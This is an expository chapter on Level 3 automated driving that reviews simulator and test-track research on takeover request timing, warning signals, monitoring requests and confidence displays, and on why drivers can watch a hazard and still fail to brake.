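In November 2026, Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* described Mercedes-Benz and BMW as having left Level 3 for the time being, while driver assistance took on more tasks and robotaxis spread. Much of the remaining activity is in China, where two models received conditional market access in 2025. Hua and colleagues list nine brands that had announced licences to test Level 3 cars on Chinese roads, including BYD, Arcfox, Deepal, Mercedes-Benz and BMW, but a test licence does not allow a company to sell the system.

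Volkswagen plans to put Level 3 in customers' cars in China in the second half of 2027, starting with the ID. Unyx 06 and 07, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*. Volkswagen is developing the system with the Chinese company Horizon Robotics. China's new mandatory standard will apply by then, including its rules on system status and user information.

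In the United States, General Motors (GM) has announced an eyes-off motorway system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, and later for large petrol SUVs and pickups. Turquoise lights on the dashboard and exterior mirrors will show when the system is driving. *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports that GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, rejects the Level 3 label. He distinguishes systems that need a human ready to take over from those that do not, and wants GM to skip the first kind.

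Whether GM succeeds depends on what the car does when it reaches a limit and the driver does not respond. Walford cites earlier reports of a system that would still need a driver for motorway exits. Anderson's description is fair if the car can reach a reasonably safe stopping place without the driver's help. If the driver has to take over, they will have a Level 3 driver's duties whatever GM calls the system, and will need to know that before looking away.

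## Experiments on the timing and form of the takeover request

Most of what has been published about how quickly drivers take over comes from academic research, nearly all of it done in driving simulators. The makers of Level 3 cars have published very little about their customers' takeover times. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) estimated in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* that at least 200 experiments had been published. In a typical one, a volunteer reads or plays a game while a simulated car drives itself. A chime sounds, and the computer records how long the volunteer takes to brake or steer. That time is easy to measure, but it does not show whether the volunteer then drove safely.

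### The steps of a takeover

A takeover has about six steps, which partly overlap.

| Step | What the driver does | What experimenters can record |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears, sees or feels the signal | Time until the eyes leave the book or screen |
| Look up | Turns to the road | Time until the eyes reach the road |
| Understand | Works out where other vehicles are and what they are doing | Mirror checks |
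| Decide | Chooses to brake, steer or carry on | Little that is separate from the steps on either side |
| Act | Takes the wheel, finds the pedals, brakes or steers | Hands-on time and takeover time |
| Stabilise | Holds a steady lane position and speed | Swerving, harsh braking, collisions |

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) measures takeover time from the request, or from the start of the hazard if there is no request, until the driver intervenes. Many laboratories count an intervention as soon as the steering wheel turns by two degrees or the brake pedal moves by a tenth of its travel. Takeover time therefore covers at most the first five steps, and a startled jerk of the wheel counts as an intervention just as a considered lane change does.

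Hands on the wheel are an even poorer sign that a driver is back in control. In simulators, drivers usually touch the wheel within two seconds, which leaves little time to assess the traffic. How soon they touch it also depends on what they were holding. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than perceiving and understanding the request. A driver with empty hands might grip the wheel before noticing a lorry alongside, while one holding a tablet might understand the traffic before reaching the wheel. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that neither hands on the wheel nor eyes on the road is closely related to a safe takeover.

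### Why short notice makes takeovers worse

Most later experiments follow a design from 2013. In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues put drivers in a moving simulator and gave them a visually demanding task. The drivers then had either five or seven seconds to take over, and the researchers compared them with people who had been driving manually. With five seconds, drivers decided and reacted faster, but their reactions were generally worse.

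Simple arithmetic explains much of this. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed 25 earlier experiments, and Zhang and colleagues repeat its mean takeover times for the four most common time budgets. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, and the budget is the time until it gets there. If the car holds its speed until the driver brakes, stopping in time requires a deceleration of at least *v*/(2*t*), where *v* is the speed and *t* is the time left when braking starts.

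| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s | 7.5 m/s² |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s | 7.1 m/s² |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s | 4.2 m/s² |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s | 3.5 m/s² |

With three seconds' warning instead of seven, the average driver acts nearly two seconds sooner but has to brake twice as hard. The required deceleration is not far below the 9 m/s² that police measured for the Uber car in Tempe.

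Zhang and colleagues also note that drivers who have enough time check their mirrors and settle into a good driving position before taking over. A driver with three seconds can hardly do either, and may swerve into a lane without knowing whether it is empty. A slower takeover can therefore be a better one, and Zhang and colleagues advise designers not to treat a low average takeover time as a goal in itself. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) likewise concludes that drivers respond to conflicts more safely when the request comes earlier.

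### Drivers who are not in a hurry

Eriksson and Stanton also ran an experiment without time pressure. They asked 26 people to read a newspaper or monitor the system, and to take over when the car prompted them. The participants were aged 20 to 52 and drove at a simulated 70 mph, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). Clark, Stanton and Revell report in *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover* that takeover times ranged from 1.97 to 25.75 seconds, with a median of 4.56. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

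The table below converts these times into distances. The speeds are the two German limits of Mercedes-Benz's system and the maximum under Regulation 157.

| Speed | Ten seconds | Mean in Zhang and colleagues (2.72 s) | Median without time pressure (4.56 s) | Slowest without time pressure (25.75 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 45 m | 76 m | 429 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 72 m | 120 m | 680 m |
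| 130 km/h | 361 m | 98 m | 165 m | 930 m |

Ten seconds seems to be plenty of time for the average driver, but the slowest would need more than twice that. If the slowest driver's car had started to stop after ten seconds, as Regulation 157 permits, it would have been stationary in its lane well before they took the wheel.

A driver who took 25.75 seconds to take over may have been able to do it faster. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so, and people with no reason to hurry may finish the paragraph they are reading first. This distinction also matters for blame, because a driver who could have responded in five seconds, and understood that they had to, is in a different position from one who needed 25.

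The drivers most likely to crash are also hard to see in an average, because only a few drivers are far slower than the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times tended to vary more in conditions where the average was longer. De Winter and colleagues conclude that time budgets of five or seven seconds are not sufficient, even though the average driver takes over in one to four seconds. The published averages are also somewhat too low, because they leave out participants who never responded.

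It would be just as misleading to use emergency experiments to set the notice for a routine motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton warned against this, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. The car can usually predict an exit minutes ahead. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues mention, the request came with a 60-second countdown, and drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average.

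### What slows drivers down

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Most studies tested several conditions, which produced 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.8 seconds, the longest coming from the countdown experiment, and their overall mean was 2.72 seconds. The next table gives the differences Zhang and colleagues found between conditions within the same experiment.

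| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer rather than shorter time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed rather than alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic rather than an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, rather than no task | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |

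*Based on five or fewer studies.

A film on the car's own screen delays the average driver by perhaps a third of a second, whereas a handheld phone or tablet delays them by more than a second. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if takeovers can be urgent.

Surprisingly, age had no clear effect, although some experiments compared groups with average ages of about 20 and 70. Older drivers may react more slowly but make up for this by choosing to take over sooner or by becoming less absorbed in other tasks.

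The comparisons are more reliable than the overall mean, which mixes very different tasks, signals and degrees of urgency. Zhang and colleagues state that their analysis cannot be used to set a safe time budget, because crashes depend on the rare, very slow responses.

### Light, sound and touch

A light alone is a poor takeover request because a driver who is reading may not see it or may not think it urgent. In the few experiments that compared them, drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner on average when the request included sound or vibration than when it was purely visual.

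Once a request includes sound, further changes shorten takeover times by less. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for a typical urgent request with sound, and 1.80 seconds if the car adds vibration. They suggest that researchers spend less effort on new signals and more on preparing drivers. Signals that point towards the hazard didn't shorten takeover times, although they might help drivers choose a better manoeuvre.

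*Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) tested requests without sound, which used a picture on a display, a vibrating seat, or both. None of the 40 participants reported hearing loss, so half wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise. Participants had to brake and steer around roadworks that blocked the middle lane of a simulated three-lane motorway.

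| Signal | First response | First evasive steering |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 1.61 s | 2.50 s |
| Vibration | 1.65 s | 2.55 s |
| Both | 1.38 s | 2.13 s |

Drivers who received the picture and vibration together began to steer about 0.4 seconds sooner, in which time a car travels about 10 metres at the experiment's speed of 60 mph. The participants with earplugs did not differ significantly from the others, but with 20 people in each group, Chu and colleagues could have missed a small difference. Earplugs also cannot reproduce the habits of someone who has lived with hearing loss for years, such as looking around more.

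The requests that participants reacted to fastest again led to the roughest driving. These requests combined a picture and vibration as a plain alarm, and the car's peak acceleration (which includes braking and swerving) averaged 9.1 m/s². When the same two signals showed the position of an approaching car, the average peak was 7.6 m/s². Some messages are also hard to understand through vibration alone. Vibrations that indicated which way to steer, without a picture, led to the slowest takeovers, at 2.94 seconds.

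This suggests using a plain alarm when the driver has very little time and a more informative signal when there is more. When the driver has ten seconds to take over, a slightly slower but smoother takeover seems better.

### Speech

A voice can convey more than a chime, but it takes longer. People speak two or three words a second, so a 15-word sentence uses at least half of a ten-second budget. Zhang and colleagues did not separate speech from other sounds in their analysis, so their results can't show which works better.

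Clark and colleagues studied spoken handovers between people. Forty volunteers, in pairs of strangers, took turns driving in a simulator. In one scripted version, the outgoing driver went through a checklist of controls, hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and next action, and the incoming driver repeated the answers. In another, the incoming driver asked whatever seemed necessary. A third version had only a 60-second countdown.

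After trying the scripts, the volunteers changed what they told each other when they could hand over freely. Clark and colleagues recommend that a spoken handover should be efficient, put the most important information first, suit the situation and allow for personal preferences. That seems sensible for a motorway exit, where there is time to talk, but a driver facing a sudden lane closure does not need to hear about the fuel. Both speakers in the experiment were people, so it cannot show how well drivers would respond to a car's voice.

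### Scent

In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) added the smell of peppermint to an audible takeover request. Their 18 participants first sat through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving with nothing else to do. The average takeover time was 3.78 seconds with sound alone, 3.18 seconds when the cue to release the scent came with the sound, and 2.12 seconds when the cue came three seconds before the sound.

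The early scent probably doesn't explain the faster takeovers, because participants reported smelling it in only two of eight trials. An experimenter sprayed the scent by hand, and nobody measured when it reached the driver. Equipment problems reduced the 54 planned trials to 33, and each arrangement had its own driving scenario, so the scenarios might explain the differences. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the results as ideas for further research. Sixteen of the 33 trials ended in a collision, so none of the arrangements made the situation safe.

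A more basic drawback is that scent works slowly. In a pilot test, people noticed it about three seconds after the spray, by which time many drivers would already have responded to a chime. It also lingers, so the experimenters had to air the room for at least five minutes between trials. Scent might be useful as an early reminder, but a car could not rely on it to get an urgent response.

### Warnings that escalate

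Regulation 157 requires the warning to escalate within four seconds, and Hua and colleagues also recommend escalation. There is little direct experimental evidence for it, and they acknowledge that tests of interface designs in general have not shown consistent improvements in takeover times or in where drivers look. Urgency can also have drawbacks. In one study they describe, red ambient lighting shortened reaction times without improving the takeovers, and may have distracted drivers.

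Average takeover time is the wrong measure of whether escalating warnings work, because most simulator participants take over within four seconds, before the louder stage begins. Even a very effective second stage would barely change the average. A better experiment would give absorbed or drowsy drivers either a constant or an escalating warning and count how many had still not responded after ten seconds. Non-responses this long are rare among alert volunteers, so the experiment would need far more than the usual 20 to 40 participants.

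### The first seconds of manual driving

In a 2014 simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues, as reported by Hua and colleagues, drivers typically took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation disengaged, and up to 40 seconds to regain fully stable control. Unpredictable disengagement contributed to the delay, because drivers were slow to turn their attention back to the road. These figures are compatible with the average of 2.72 seconds, which measures only the time to the driver's first intervention. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds.

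Sun and colleagues studied this period with 41 drivers, each of whom took control 32 times on a simulated motorway at 100 km/h. Before taking control, the drivers were watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading a book. They had four, six, eight or ten seconds' notice of roadworks in their lane, and had to slow down and change lanes to the right in traffic. Pressing the brake switched the automation off immediately.

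More than a quarter of these takeovers ended in a collision. Sun and colleagues analysed 200 collisions, about 57% of the total, which implies roughly 350 in 1,312 takeovers. The rate includes demanding trials with the shortest time budgets and heaviest traffic, so it is not the failure rate for ten seconds' notice. It does show that takeover time is a limited measure of how well a takeover goes, since a driver can brake promptly and still hit something a few seconds later.

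They then tried to predict the collisions with a computer model of a driver who misjudges distances, is alarmed by objects that rapidly appear to grow larger, and acts after a delay. The model adjusts these weaknesses to match what the real driver did in the previous half-second, then simulates the next three seconds. It predicted 89.5% of the 200 collisions at least half a second ahead and 58.5% at least two seconds ahead. A version without the human weaknesses predicted 41.5% at least half a second ahead and none at least two seconds ahead.

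A car with such a model might be able to correct a bad takeover, although at 100 km/h it travels only 14 metres in half a second. All 200 of these cases ended in a collision, so a model that always predicted a crash would score 100% on the same test, and the percentages don't show how often this model would raise a false alarm.

### What simulators leave out

Participants in these experiments usually know that a request is coming. They took over 18 times in 45 minutes in Chu and colleagues' experiment and 32 times in 80 minutes in Sun and colleagues', which is once every two and a half minutes in both. Eriksson and Stanton issued requests every 30 to 45 seconds. A commuter who has gone three weeks without a request will be much less prepared. Even one earlier takeover speeds up the next by about a second, and 92 of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis tested the same people in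 more than one condition.

The sessions are also short. De Winter and colleagues calculated a median driving time of 36 minutes, including practice, which gives participants little opportunity to become drowsy. But simulators may also slow people down, since a driver who cannot get hurt has less reason to hurry. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues therefore think simulators may be better at showing which conditions slow drivers down than at giving exact times for real roads.

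De Winter and colleagues criticise the standard experiment more fundamentally. In it, the car detects an obstacle seven seconds ahead and asks the driver to deal with it. At 120 km/h the obstacle is 233 metres away, and a car that can reliably detect it at that distance should be able to brake for it. They suspect that researchers like time budgets of five to seven seconds partly because these produce an exciting but manageable task and tidy data, and they admit they took part enthusiastically themselves.

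The criticism is largely right about cars approved under Regulation 157, which must stop for a stationary vehicle without the driver's help. It applies less to comparisons between signals, because drivers who overlook a light while reading in an artificial emergency are likely to overlook it on a real motorway too. But the experiments seldom include an unexpected request after a long, uneventful trip with the car still driving competently, which is what drivers of these cars would normally face.

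### Are ten seconds enough?

Some evidence supports the ten-second minimum. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 17 experiments that considered ten seconds adequate, and Hua and colleagues describe a recent experiment in which drivers dealt safely with a simple road blockage in that time. An awake driver who notices the request can almost always put down a book and take hold of the wheel within ten seconds.

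Drivers may need more time when they are absorbed in a task or the traffic is complicated. Hua and colleagues cite research by Kuehn and others suggesting that ten seconds may be too short for people who are reading or using a tablet. In another experiment they describe, people who had been playing a game knew less about the surrounding traffic than people who had been watching short videos, who knew less than people listening to a novel. Hua and colleagues suggest 12 to 15 seconds or more for demanding situations, and conclude that no single time suits every situation.

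So ten seconds is a reasonable minimum for getting a response, but it does not ensure that the driver understands the traffic. This matters less if the car keeps driving throughout the request, as it does under Regulation 157. A driver then makes better use of the ten seconds by looking around for eight of them before taking the wheel than by grabbing it after two, while the car is still driving competently. For planned events there is little reason to limit the request to ten seconds, and de Winter and colleagues suggest 20 or more.

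A driver who responds promptly could also be blamed unfairly. If someone takes over three seconds after the chime and drifts into another car five seconds later, the car's log would show a quick response followed by five seconds of manual driving, as if the driver had been fully in control and made a mistake. Merat's results suggest that many drivers would still have been reorienting themselves. When German courts decide whether someone took over without delay, they should allow time for the driver to look at the traffic.

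## Experiments on warning drivers before a takeover is needed

A Level 3 car cannot always give its driver ten seconds' notice of a takeover, because its sensors detect some hazards less than ten seconds ahead. But it often has weaker evidence of a possible hazard earlier. For example, its map may show a crossing 200 metres ahead where a pedestrian might step out. Researchers have tested two ways of passing this evidence on to the driver. A monitoring request is a prompt to watch the road briefly because a takeover request may follow. A confidence display continuously shows how well the system is performing.

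Unlike monitoring requests, the yellow lights in Mercedes-Benz's cars announced a takeover that was certain to come. Many monitoring requests are not followed by a takeover, so it matters how drivers respond to later requests as well as to the first.

### Zebra crossings in a simulator

In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) put 41 people in a stationary simulator in Munich and asked them to play Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while the car drove itself. In town, the car travelled at 50 km/h and passed five zebra crossings in each session. Nobody crossed at three of them, but at the other two, pedestrians walked out from behind a bus stop or a parked lorry when the car was five seconds away.

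Every participant drove two sessions. In one, the car issued only takeover requests. When the pedestrians appeared, it gave a sharp double beep, showed an orange picture of hands on a wheel, asked the driver aloud to take over and switched the automation off. In the other, it also issued a monitoring request 12 seconds before every crossing, using a gong, a yellow eye on the dashboard and the spoken words "Please monitor". The automation kept driving, and if nobody crossed, the car cancelled the request after the crossing.

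| At crossings with pedestrians | Takeover request only | Monitoring request first |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road when the takeover request came | 15 of 67 cases | 61 of 68 cases |
| Hand on the wheel | 2.64 s after the takeover request | 0.38 s before it |
| Start of braking | 2.30 s after | 1.86 s after |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.56 s | 2.83 s |
| Hardest braking | 8.7 m/s² | 8.4 m/s² |

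The time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the pedestrian at its current speed. It was longer with the monitoring request, so drivers kept a larger safety margin. The small difference in maximum braking could be due to chance.

Drivers took 1.85 seconds on average to look up after a monitoring request, and the slowest took 3.84 seconds, within the seven seconds before a takeover request could follow. They took over needlessly, by braking, at only one of the 114 empty crossings. Between crossings they looked at the road about 18% of the time, compared with 16% in the other session, so the requests did not lead them to monitor the road constantly.

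With a monitoring request, drivers had a hand on the wheel three seconds earlier but braked only 0.44 seconds earlier, in which time the car covers six metres. Lu and colleagues point out that braking at 8 m/s² for an extra 0.44 seconds takes another 13 km/h off the speed, which could decide whether a pedestrian survives. A driver who looks up from a game and sees someone on a crossing doesn't need long to work out what to do, so a monitoring request might help more where the driver has to check mirrors and choose a lane.

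The simulated car's automation also switched off as soon as it issued a takeover request, so even a fraction of a second's delay mattered. Inagaki and Sheridan ranked this kind of request last of their four. UN Regulation 157 requires the automation to keep driving during the request, and in a car that does so on a motorway, reacting half a second later would usually make little difference.

The experiment also could not separate the effect of a monitoring request from that of earlier notice. Drivers might have done just as well with a takeover request 12 seconds before the crossing. But the car could not yet determine at that point whether anyone would cross, so it would have had to hand over control at all five crossings instead of two.

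### Requests that lead to nothing

Two in five monitoring requests in Munich led to a takeover. On real roads the share would probably be far smaller, even with a good system. Suppose a car drives through 10,000 stretches of road in a few months and needs its driver to take over in ten of them. A predictor that flags nine of those ten stretches and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would issue about 510 monitoring requests, and about one in 57 of them would lead to a takeover.

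People tend to respond less to a warning after a few false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In experiments by Shlomo Breznitz, participants were told they would receive an electric shock in three minutes, and could pay to weaken it by pressing a pedal. After the experimenter cancelled the shock, fewer of them pressed the pedal at the next warning, and those who did pressed it later and fewer times.

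Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, looked for the same effect in videos of the Munich drivers. Everyone looked up at every monitoring request, but not everyone got ready to drive. At the third request, the videos showed the hands clearly enough to judge for six drivers whose first two requests had not led to a takeover and three who had already taken over twice. Three of the six freed their hands, for example by putting the tablet down, and so did all three of the others. Feet could be judged for four drivers in each group, and only the four who had already taken over twice got theirs ready. Groups this small can only suggest a pattern, though it is the one Breznitz found. Some drivers also played on briefly before looking up, or went back to their game before they had passed the crossing.

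Preparing seems to have helped drivers brake sooner. At the second takeover, drivers with a foot over the brake pedal began to brake after 1.20 seconds, compared with 2.00 seconds for those with both feet well away from the pedals. The drivers chose how far to prepare, so part of the difference may be that more alert people both prepared and braked sooner.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish false alarms, which come from a detection error, from unnecessary alarms, where the danger was plausible but did not materialise. They cite experiments with collision warnings by Lees and Lee and by Naujoks and others, in which unnecessary alarms harmed drivers' responses less than false alarms did because drivers could understand them. A request before an empty zebra crossing is an unnecessary alarm. If a car issued a request because an internal score had dropped, with nothing unusual in view, the driver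 would probably take it for a false alarm. This gives designers a good reason to tie monitoring requests to things drivers can see when they look up, such as a crossing or a row of traffic cones.

Yin, Shao and Zhang (2024), in *The monitoring requests on young driver's fatigue and take-over performance*, extended the test from 14 minutes to an hour. Their 25 young drivers sat through automated driving on a quiet simulated motorway and could use their phones. With monitoring requests, they reacted faster to the takeover request, kept a longer time to collision and reported a lower workload. Using a phone kept them more alert but made no difference to how well they took over. The study supports the Munich result under more tiring conditions, but an hour is far too short to show how drivers respond after months of monitoring requests with no takeover needed.

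### Where a confidence figure could come from

A confidence display has to use something the car can measure. The simplest source is the state of the sensors, including how far they reach in the rain, how clearly they detect lane markings, and whether camera and radar data match. Object-recognition software usually gives each label a score, and engineers can also run several versions of the software and measure how often their results differ. In Tempe, Uber's system kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, a sign of uncertainty that the operator never saw. A carmaker could also use records of where other cars have issued takeover requests.

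None of these measurements is a probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) showed that image-recognition networks tend to be overconfident, so labels they score at 90% are right less than 90% of the time. A car's scores are calibrated if nine in ten of the moments it marks as 90% safe prove safe. Engineers can check this by grouping past moments by score and counting how many in each group proved safe, and can then correct the scores.

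Engineers first have to decide what "safe" means and over what period. Suppose it means the car can get through the next minute without needing the driver. If the probability is 90% for each minute, and the minutes are independent, the chance that the car needs help at least once in ten minutes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, which is too high for the driver to start watching a film. The per-minute figure has to stay well above 99% for normal Level 3 driving, and people find it hard to grasp the differences between values that high. Such figures are also hard to check. Engineers need about 3,000 moments marked 99.9% safe, without a single failure, to show at 95% confidence that such moments fail less than once in a thousand.

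A calibrated display can still be useless. If a car needs its driver once every ten hours, it could show 99.8% during every minute of every trip and be right on average. To help the driver, the figure must also drop before the car needs help. A correction that engineers worked out in clear weather may fail in snow, and a car that hasn't detected an obstacle may show high confidence just before hitting it.

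### What confidence displays did for drivers

Experiments on confidence displays have mostly studied what drivers do when the display is accurate. In a simulator, the experimenter decides both when the display shows low confidence and when the automation fails, and can match the two as closely as desired.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), whose experiment Lu and colleagues describe, showed drivers a symbol for uncertainty in unclear situations, such as when the vehicle ahead was driving between two lanes. The car issued no takeover requests, so drivers had to decide whether to step in. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol intervened with more time left before a collision. The symbol is a simple two-state warning that works much like a monitoring request.

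Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested a continuous display in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*. Their 59 Swedish drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself through snow, and the display showed one group how well the car could cope. That group trusted the car less than the other group did. They also took control faster when necessary, yet spent more time looking away from the road. This combination is close to the ideal for Level 3. The drivers may have used the display to decide when it was safe to look away.

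Kunze and colleagues, in *Automation transparency* (2019), displayed uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat and a number while drivers did a visual search task. The drivers adjusted where they looked according to the uncertainty and took over more safely. But their workload rose and they did worse at the search task, because they had to look at both the task and the display. Lu and colleagues also mention the opposite problem in other experiments, where drivers who wanted to do something else neglected the display.

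### Vibration and platoon displays

Vibration might inform drivers without competing for their eyes. In *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) had people play Fruit Ninja in a simulator while a car drove itself, and gave some of them vibrations that stood for different road and traffic situations. The group with vibrations answered more questions about the situation correctly and looked up less often. They did not find the vibrations disruptive, and both groups' game scores were about the same.

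The simulated car was Level 4 and nobody had to take over, so the experiment can't show whether knowing more about the traffic would have led to better driving. Looking up less leaves the driver free to play, but a vibration can convey only what the car has detected. A driver who occasionally looks through the windscreen has a small chance of noticing something the car has missed.

*In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning* (Hager, Sabry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a display for a car that automatically follows ten metres behind another at 80 km/h. The display showed whether the two cars were connected and how many metres apart they were, and an alarm sounded if the gap became too small. Fifty people each drove six times on a moving platform, three times with the display and three times without. In every trial the leading car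 eventually braked, the connection broke and the driver had to react.

Without the display, drivers intervened about 80% more often while the platoon was still working normally. The display therefore reassured them, which is useful because needless braking breaks up a platoon, but it did not make the emergency safer.

| Braking by the leading car | Trials with a collision, display on | Display off |
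|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 38.8% | 20.0% |
| 4 m/s² | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| 6 m/s² | 32.7% | 18.0% |

The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.109), but drivers with the display did worse at all three levels of braking. This may be because drivers without it had already dropped back, nervous about the short gap. A car that keeps its speed ten metres behind another hits it about 1.8 seconds after the car in front starts braking at 6 m/s², so a driver has almost no time to use what a display shows.

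Hager and colleagues also found no effect on reaction time. But that analysis included only trials in which the following car was at least two seconds behind, or 44 metres at 80 km/h, so it can't show how drivers reacted at ten metres. Hager and colleagues describe the following car as Level 3, but its driver had to supervise and step in without a request, which is a Level 2 duty.

### Drivers who watched and still crashed

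Monitoring requests and confidence displays are meant to get the driver to look at the road in time. The strongest evidence that looking may not be enough comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a test-track study near Gothenburg. The 106 drivers, all Volvo Cars employees, used a car whose Level 2 automation steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. For 76 of them, the car would not brake for an obstacle at the end of the drive.

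Those 76 drivers followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved to reveal either a stationary inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag about 60 metres ahead. A car braking fully from 70 km/h stops in just over 20 metres, so drivers had roughly two seconds to start braking. They could also steer around the obstacle. Twenty-one of the 76 (28%) hit it while looking at it.

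The drivers had all learned beforehand that they must supervise the car and that it had limits, and 60 of them had attended a detailed class. If they looked away too much during the drive, messages reminded them to watch the road, and they did. Yet Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) report in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* that 95% of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle crashed, but they gave that rating after the event, when a crash may have affected their memory.

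Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers can look at a threat, or hold the wheel, without understanding that it is up to them to act. In their view, drivers whose car has driven faultlessly for half an hour learn to expect it to brake, and keep waiting until it is too late.

Lu and colleagues found a milder version in the Munich simulator. They told every participant that the car would issue a takeover request only if it detected the danger. In a final session, the car issued a monitoring request before a crossing, pedestrians walked out, and no takeover request followed. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, although all three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request.

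The other 35 drivers stopped in time, but began to brake 2.37 seconds after the pedestrians appeared. They braked about as late in the session without monitoring requests, when most of them had been looking at a game but heard a takeover request. The benefit of a clear view of the crossing roughly offset the loss of the takeover request.

More practice with a reliable car does not seem to prevent late interventions. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) reports an experiment in which drivers used a reliable Level 2 system on several simulated drives before it failed. Two of the 22 drivers hit an obstacle, and eight of those who intervened late came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

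Watching the road still helps. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. Drivers who had been doing a visual task on a screen near the gear lever took longer to resume control, and left their lane more often, than drivers who had only been reading signs along the road. In Gothenburg, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid comparatively little attention to the road during the preceding half-hour, according to an analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite. But even drivers who are watching the road may not respond well if they expect the car to brake.

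### What a message would have to change

A monitoring request changes where drivers look, but to prevent the crashes in Gothenburg, a message would also have to make them expect to brake themselves. "Please monitor" doesn't make clear who should brake, and drivers could reasonably take it to mean that the car will alert them again if they need to act. "Watch for pedestrians, the car may not stop" would be clearer.

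Clearer wording might not be enough. The drivers in Gothenburg had been told much the same thing in training, and the car's behaviour over the next 30 minutes seems to have outweighed it. Lu and colleagues suggest varying the proportion of monitoring requests that lead to a takeover request, to test whether drivers then rely less on takeover requests. In the Munich experiment, every pedestrian came with a takeover request until the last session, so drivers may have learned to react to the beep and ignore the pedestrian. Practising with a simulated silent failure might correct that, though the effect of a single experience may not last.

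A takeover request solves the problem by making it clear that the driver must take over. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that nobody crashed when a car drove itself completely and issued a takeover request before the same kind of obstacle appeared. This is good evidence for clearly transferring the driving task, but it doesn't show that a warning would make a supervising driver brake, because these drivers were already driving manually when they had to avoid the obstacle. They also looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers did for up to 15 seconds after a request, so the transfer did not immediately restore normal attention.

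Monitoring requests also make it less clear who is responsible. Lu and colleagues describe their system as dropping from Level 3 to Level 2 until the car has passed the crossing. During that time, the driver must watch for hazards and brake for them, even though the automation is still on and behaving as before. A driver who sees a pedestrian and waits for a takeover request has control and knows the pedestrian is there, but is mistaken about what the car will do. It would be fair to blame that driver only if the car or its maker had made clear that a monitoring request means the driver may have to brake without being asked.

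British law would not let a carmaker depend on this arrangement. A driver who failed to brake after a monitoring request would normally keep the user-in-charge's immunity, because the car had not issued a transition demand. A car in Britain could still use monitoring requests to help drivers prepare, as long as it remained safe when drivers ignored the requests.

### Trust, workload and constant information

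Of the 38 drivers in Munich, 31 preferred the version with monitoring requests. With the requests, average workload fell from 26.5 to 20.6 and confidence in the system rose from 75 to 84, both on scales from 0 to 100. Workload fell even though the requests gave drivers more to do. Drivers could put the game down in their own time, and they reported feeling less rushed and less frustrated than when a takeover request came without warning.

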